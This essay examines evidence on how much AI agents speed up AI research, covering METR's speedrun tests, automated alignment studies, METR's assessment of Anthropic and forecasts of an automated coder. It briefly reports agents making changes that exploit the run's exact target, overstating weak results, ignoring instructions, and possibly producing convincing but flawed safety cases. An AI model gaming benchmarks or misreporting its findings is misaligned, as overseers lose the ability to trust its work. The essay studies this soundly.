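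METR then started six models from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.6 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the chips for its experiments. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore timed the promising versions again, at least 40 times each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, or roughly a second of training time each.

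The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3 per cent after spending $3,300, the same gain expected from a person with that budget at $2,500 for each 1 per cent. METR estimates that human work on the speedrun is worth about $250,000 in total, and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on its progress.

The horizon can overstate how much money an agent saves. Suppose an agent achieves a 1 per cent gain for its first $500 but only another 0.32 per cent for the next $2,800. Its horizon is $3,300, but a sensible research manager would stop it after $500 and go back to paying people. A person would have needed $2,500 to achieve the same 1 per cent gain, so the agent would save $2,000. Running the agent again wouldn't double the gain, because it would mostly find the same improvements.

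The human estimate matters a great deal:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The measured gains of 1 and 1.5 per cent don't depend on this assumption, so they are more reliable.

Those gains also include some from changes that the speedrun's maintainer wouldn't accept. The maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to merge, but they accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target at which the run ends, for example by freezing part of the model just before it got there. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's new way of loading data the "coolest one" and described most of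 the other changes as "fiddling with knobs".

The agents were poor value partly because METR's set-up gave them 32 chips at all times. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. A more economical set-up would have cost less, but METR doubts that it would have led the agents to better ideas. A different approach might produce better ideas. Kirgis and colleagues cite a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline on the speedrun.

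The speedrun is also a small and partial sample of AI research. In an April note on the contest's history, METR (2026) pointed out that a model with 124 million parameters may respond to different improvements than one with more than 100 billion. The contest's history also leaves out every idea that failed. Models may also already know some of the answers. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, the agents reused later contestants' tricks from memory, so METR excluded those runs from its results.

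### Alignment research with a measurable goal

Like speed, some goals of alignment research can be scored. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, and public benchmarks measure some alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested AI agents on ten alignment failures. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure on several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which makes it less likely that the agents had just tuned the model to particular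 test questions.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best methods. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

The comparison favours the agents, because an agent could try a method, look at the scores and try again, while the researchers had only one attempt. The study compared the agents' best methods with those single attempts. People with the same chance to experiment might have closed the gap. Still, the agents found methods that worked, apparently without needing an expert to suggest a direction, and that practical result holds for a company that already has a good benchmark.

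Anthropic reported an even larger advantage on the single problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0 per cent, the performance of the weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor got 60 points on a test and the strong model got 80, a method that reached 70 would score 50 per cent. Two researchers scored about 23 per cent after a week. Claude-based agents scored 97 per cent, using about 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing.

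Anthropic calls this an open-ended project because the agents designed all the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a checkable task because a program scored the results. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more for judging whether AI could run a laboratory, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

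### Unpublished research questions

Most research questions have no program to score the answers, so one way to judge AI's answers is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

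Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing credits, and full web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work.

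The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors rated the papers' originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. They mainly criticized poorly chosen data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents' first ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. The agents then tested them on small datasets, some artificial, and presented the failures as findings, although the experiments were too small to settle the question. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, even though each finished with time left and had spent less than half of its model credits.

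The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts over dozens of rounds, but these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment. The agents also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but consider the papers too poor for bias to explain the result. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. A capable researcher with only six days might also have failed to write an acceptable paper, so the test shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but not how they compare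 with a person under the same limits.

The choice of software doesn't seem to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and saw nearly all the same problems.

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed models the work up to each of those moments and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

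The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent overall. The improvement between models is still informative, although the judge and the models being tested were all versions of Claude.

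### What a reliable score makes possible

Agents do best when a program can score their work, largely because they can then succeed even if most of their attempts fail. If each of an agent's ideas has a 2 per cent chance of working, an agent that can test 100 independent ideas and recognise a success has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If it can't tell which ideas work and has to pick one at random, its chance is still 2 per cent. People can use a score in the same way, but an agent can make many more attempts without getting tired.

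AI agents need more than an easily measured score to make large gains. In the NanoGPT test, which measures training time, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and improved the result by 1 per cent. Contributors had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so further gains needed better ideas than an agent could find by changing settings.

Mistakes may also go unnoticed when the work can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks like this, and that agents could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors detect. This is an argument, not a test result. In the shadow evaluations, agents did draw conclusions that their evidence didn't justify, which gives the argument some support, but the expert reviewers caught the errors.

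Newer models have probably improved on most of these results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 on the speedrun. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, which should lower the cost of each improvement. It also scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, up from 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Solving these puzzles is more like research than following instructions is, although each puzzle still has a definite solution.

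There is less evidence of improvement on open-ended research. In METR's tests of November 2026, models still failed to design useful evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. No one has yet run such a test on the latest models, so the study's two rejections are evidence only about the models of mid-2026, and later models may do better.

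## Measurements inside AI companies

The companies that build frontier models can measure AI's contribution to real research by counting the code their models write, recording which research tasks agents complete, and comparing unreleased models with older ones. They also decide which figures to publish. Anthropic released many of its own while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### AI-written code and automated research

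Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after Anthropic had filed to go public.

Even an accurate measure of the share of code written by AI wouldn't show how much AI had helped. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code, engineers may be writing as much as they used to, with total output five times as high, or a fifth as much, with the total unchanged.

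Output per engineer is a better measure. According to Anthropic, it was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

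Kwa (2026) estimated how eight times as much code affects research output. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before 2025 and that code was no wordier. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. As a simplified illustration, if code has one-third of the weight in a researcher's output and everything else has two-thirds, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

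The assumption about quality is doubtful. Demirer and colleagues found that GitHub developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code after adopting AI but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but a second person did not.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index's accuracy depends on how well Claude judges who led it.

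The index doesn't translate directly into speed either. If it measured shares of researchers' time, and the work Claude led took people no time, the other 74 per cent would still limit the gain to about 1.35×. Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people lead.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for human intervention but doesn't include how much of a person's time each finished task takes, which is the number most relevant to research speed.

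### METR's access to Anthropic

The most detailed outside check on any company's figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff members.

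In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

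Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern about helping other developers has some force, because a faster race is one of the dangers METR was studying. But the redactions mostly cover the cause of the acceleration, which is the part of the assessment that outsiders are least able to work out for themselves.

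METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also warns that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

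### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 1.9-fold increase is in the speed of improvement, not in the models' capability. If each five-point rise on the index doubles the length of task a model can complete, a company's models that gain 15 points a year double that length every four months. At 1.9 times that pace, they would double it about every two months.

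| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement | about 2×, possibly nearer 1.3× or 3× |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval in the first row, because that interval is calculated by assuming that METR's main method is correct. A value of 1.1× would mean almost no acceleration.

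Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. Zvi reports that they went from at least 1.5× in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7× in the later documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

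The result depends heavily on those three models. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newest models are the best evidence for a lasting acceleration, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine them.

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4× when all developers' models are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Understating earlier progress would exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose a company's true scores rose steadily from 100 to 120 to 140 over three evenly spaced dates. If the index gave the middle model 115, the company would seem to gain 15 points and then 25, an acceleration of almost 1.7×.

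AECI has other weaknesses. Its benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and many of the benchmarks are close to saturation. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. But it thinks AECI's growth has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

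### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. At a pace of 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would therefore still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Its detailed reasons are redacted.

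Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data.

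Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

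Answers also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In METR's (2026) survey, technical workers reported a median gain of 3× in speed but only 1.4 to 2× in value. If the Slack answers mostly reflect speed on tasks where AI is useful, a sincere report of 12× could still be far above the effect on research.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter test for such claims. If AI really makes staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to give it up in exchange for staff who do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely for Mythos. For a twelvefold gain, the same test would require staff who do 12 hours' work in every hour.

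METR had objected to Anthropic's staff surveys before, when they supported the opposite conclusion. The company's February 2026 risk report used a survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) replied that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR thinks it found in October.

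### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

She starts by splitting effective compute into training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which multiply together. Researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth, or 81-fold, into one. Training compute still supplies a factor of 3, so algorithms have to supply the other 27, which means improving three times as fast, with three triplings a year instead of one.

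Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. The factor depends on how fast compute grows. If training compute grew 5× a year and efficiency grew 3×, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.5 times as fast.

Next, she accounts for experiments by giving labour and experiment compute equal weight. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up research 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

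Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff numbers keep growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to hold the new pace. Suppose staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency would normally triple each year, the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues used. To keep algorithmic progress at twice its normal speed, a company would need 4 times the usual labour at the start, about 7 times after three months and 12 times after six. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need about 10 times the usual labour today, but calls the figure very uncertain.

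She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a large team has to divide and coordinate its work.

The equal weighting in the second step is the weakest part. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, and nobody has a good estimate of the true value. With other values, and before allowing for the easy ideas running out, the required labour changes a great deal:

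| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3× | 6.1× |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.67 | 5.8× | 42× |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The last row can also be used to test the theory. If AI labour has doubled or tripled the speed of algorithmic progress while experiment compute followed its usual trend, the elasticity must be above 0.5. METR's finding would then be some of the best evidence yet that a shortage of experiments doesn't limit research to just above its old pace. But this inference holds only if AI caused the speedup, and outsiders can't check that part of METR's conclusion.

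Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the 12× that staff reported. The agreement adds little evidence, because METR gives the staff polls hardly any weight and other reasonable assumptions in her calculation could as easily have produced 4× or 40×.

### Other explanations

Experiment compute may explain part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. In Cotra's model, quadrupling experiment compute doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, as does quadrupling labour. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to experiment compute and leaves about 44 per cent to AI. Applied to METR's estimate, that would mean Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.5 times the old rate without AI, and AI raised it further to 1.9 times.

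Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the speed-up, but that they don't settle how much is due to AI. The two explanations can overlap, because a company that spends more on running AI agents is buying research labour. An accountant would record that money as an input, and METR would count the resulting progress as AI's contribution.

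Anthropic certainly had more to spend. Todd estimates that its revenue had been growing about 10× a year, compared with 3× to 4× at OpenAI. But steady growth in spending, however fast, isn't enough to explain an acceleration. If Anthropic's budget had grown 10× a year both before and after October 2025, its models should have kept improving at a steady rate, unless each dollar had started to produce more improvement. The revenue figures alone don't show that Anthropic's inputs began growing faster than before.

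METR had data on headcount, compute and agent spending, and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026. This conclusion deserves some weight because the critics had much less information, and it would deserve more if METR could publish its reasoning. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that a share of 44 per cent wouldn't be shocking, although AI would then be one of several causes rather than the main one.

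Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can copy methods that already work, so it can improve faster than the leaders even if nobody's research speeds up. The estimate is lower, at 1.4×, when all developers' models are included, which fits this explanation.

Naam's explanation that Anthropic's models improved faster because the company was catching up should become less convincing with time, because a company in the lead has nobody left to copy. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the new pace after that, catching up can't be the reason, but Naam was probably right if the pace falls back.

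### Shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI published monthly figures from January to July on how often its agents succeed at the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks take people. Google DeepMind later published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI published a longer, more detailed series using a revised method.

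Naam calculates from these figures that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The 80 per cent horizon on METR's benchmark is far longer, at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Estimates for newer models, based on their index scores, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

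Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a factor of ten. That would still leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work has vaguer instructions, results that are harder to check, and other messiness that benchmarks leave out.

He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. This slower growth would matter more than the gap itself. If the horizon in the company's data doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, agents in real work would reach any given task length only a couple of years after reaching it on the benchmark. If it doubles more slowly, that delay keeps growing.

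However, the slower growth is harder to establish than the gap. Four months is a short period, and Google has published no series. Researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, and they are likely to choose harder and vaguer ones as models improve. The success rate for 30-minute tasks could therefore stay flat even if an agent from October would do June's tasks much better. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run its new models on a fixed set of old tasks.

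### How agents can fail often and still speed up research

Naam's figures can be reconciled with METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace at Anthropic. They concern different companies, and Naam points out that Anthropic has released no comparable data on task lengths. Both results could be true even at a single company, because agents don't need an 80 per cent success rate to save people time.

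Suppose a task takes a researcher *t* minutes, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher spends *v* minutes writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task as usual. On average, the task takes

*v* + (1 − *p*)*t*

minutes of the researcher's time, so using the agent pays off whenever *v* is less than *pt*. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that take between two and four hours. For a three-hour task, that makes the agent worthwhile if instructing and checking it takes less than 83 minutes. If it takes 20 minutes, the average falls from 180 minutes to 117, and the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.5 times as fast. If it takes an hour and a half, the agent wastes time.

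A horizon at 80 per cent success therefore shows which tasks people can hand over without much checking, but it is a much less useful guide to tasks they would supervise anyway. A researcher can also start several agents on the same problem and keep the best result, or fix a nearly correct one in a few minutes. OpenAI's agents often needed that kind of help on longer tasks.

The formula also shows that if checking a result takes as long as doing the research, an agent saves no time, whatever its success rate. AECI measures mostly tasks that are quick to check, while company task records include more that take longer, which is another reason one could accelerate while the other did not.

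Some findings would be hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion. If Anthropic gave AI to a random selection of its research teams, and the teams without it progressed at nearly the same pace, AI could not be the main cause of the acceleration. It would also count strongly against the conclusion if growth returned to its old rate while staff used AI more and more, or if Anthropic's recent models showed no acceleration on new, unsaturated benchmarks.

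Naam's conclusion would be in doubt if OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose from minutes to hours on a fixed set of tasks within a year. If Anthropic published task data showing that its agents already succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks lasting several hours, his figures would describe two companies rather than AI in general. If Anthropic's figures resembled OpenAI's, that would confirm that people can get large gains from unreliable agents, but it would not weaken METR's estimate.

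### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Whether the true figure is 1.5 or 2 matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities and includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

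In August, Anthropic thought it had not reached that level. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because models were beginning to saturate its most concrete tests.

METR reviewed the same document and had access to a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

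By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

The causal condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR thinks it is the main one. It is much less clear whether the speed condition is met, because METR's central estimate of 1.9× is just below 2× and its interval extends well to either side. METR also compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the multiple would be lower.

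However, the policy counts progress that Anthropic *expects* as well as progress it has observed. A company that sees its pace at 1.9 times the old rate, with AI's contribution growing and no visible bottleneck, would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect to reach 2×. Cotra's reading is therefore more natural, even though METR's measurements alone don't prove that progress has doubled.

The August risk report compared the current pace of research with what it would be today without AI, rather than with the past pace, which gives a lower number. If other factors would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate anyway, AI's own effect is about 1.6×. Anthropic could therefore meet a threshold based on the historical rate and still deny, under the report's definition, that AI has doubled its speed. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks,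 including where it stands against the policy.

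## Forecasts built on the trend, and how earlier ones fared

A forecast that extends METR's chart needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A common target is a working month, or 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long. The horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach that target (2^3.8 is about 13.9), so the forecast wait is 3.8 times the doubling time.

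The same calculation works for an 80 per cent success rate. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours in April 2026, so a horizon of one working month is 5.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Working month at 50% success | Working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | June 2027 | March 2028 |
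| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| One year | November 2029 | August 2031 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours puts the 50 per cent date at the end of November 2027, while starting from 66 hours puts it in July 2026.

The kind of task matters even more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. If that held for Opus 4.6, its horizon on such tasks was about 240 hours in February. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, which would add four to seven months to a forecast at 131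 days per doubling. Naam's comparison for OpenAI, a factor of 33 at 80 per cent success, would add 22 months.

Knowing when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month wouldn't be enough to predict when it can hold a job. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a month-long task to the first project of a new hire, who doesn't yet know the code or the company. It also advises against extending the trend lines much past a month, because automated research could steepen them and limits on computing power could flatten them around 2030. The writer still gave personal median forecasts beyond that point, with automated AI research by the end of 2028 and AI that beats people at more than 95 per cent of today's intellectual work a year later.

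### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated coder

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research. The group's forecasts start with a milestone it calls the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

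The group first dated this milestone by choosing the time horizon an automated coder would need, estimating the effective compute required to reach it, and calculating when a leading company would have that much. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether later doublings get easier, and the answer can move the date by more than a decade. When a reader set every doubling to be equally hard in the December 2025 version, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2042.

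The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his threshold and changes the uplift and doubling time.

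| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4×, from a survey of Anthropic staff in April | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2×, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04×, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | May 2030 |

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The forecasters corrected for Mythos Preview being ahead of the usual trend, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He acknowledged that staff may exaggerate but argued that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the growth rate much. However, the 1.25× is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4× is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth could come from asking different people.

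One reader objected that AI could make programmers much faster without replacing them. If AI instantly does 95 per cent of their work, Amdahl's law implies that they are 20 times as fast, but the company still can't ship anything without them. The group's full model deals with this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do and assuming that the share eventually reaches 100 per cent. The simple formula does neither, and its threshold of 20 is a judgement.

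The forecasters also use revenue to estimate when a company will first have an automated coder. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship, assuming slower growth than in recent years, and guess how much a company would earn at that point. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

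Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views.

### Revisions before and after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier within a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point. By April, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

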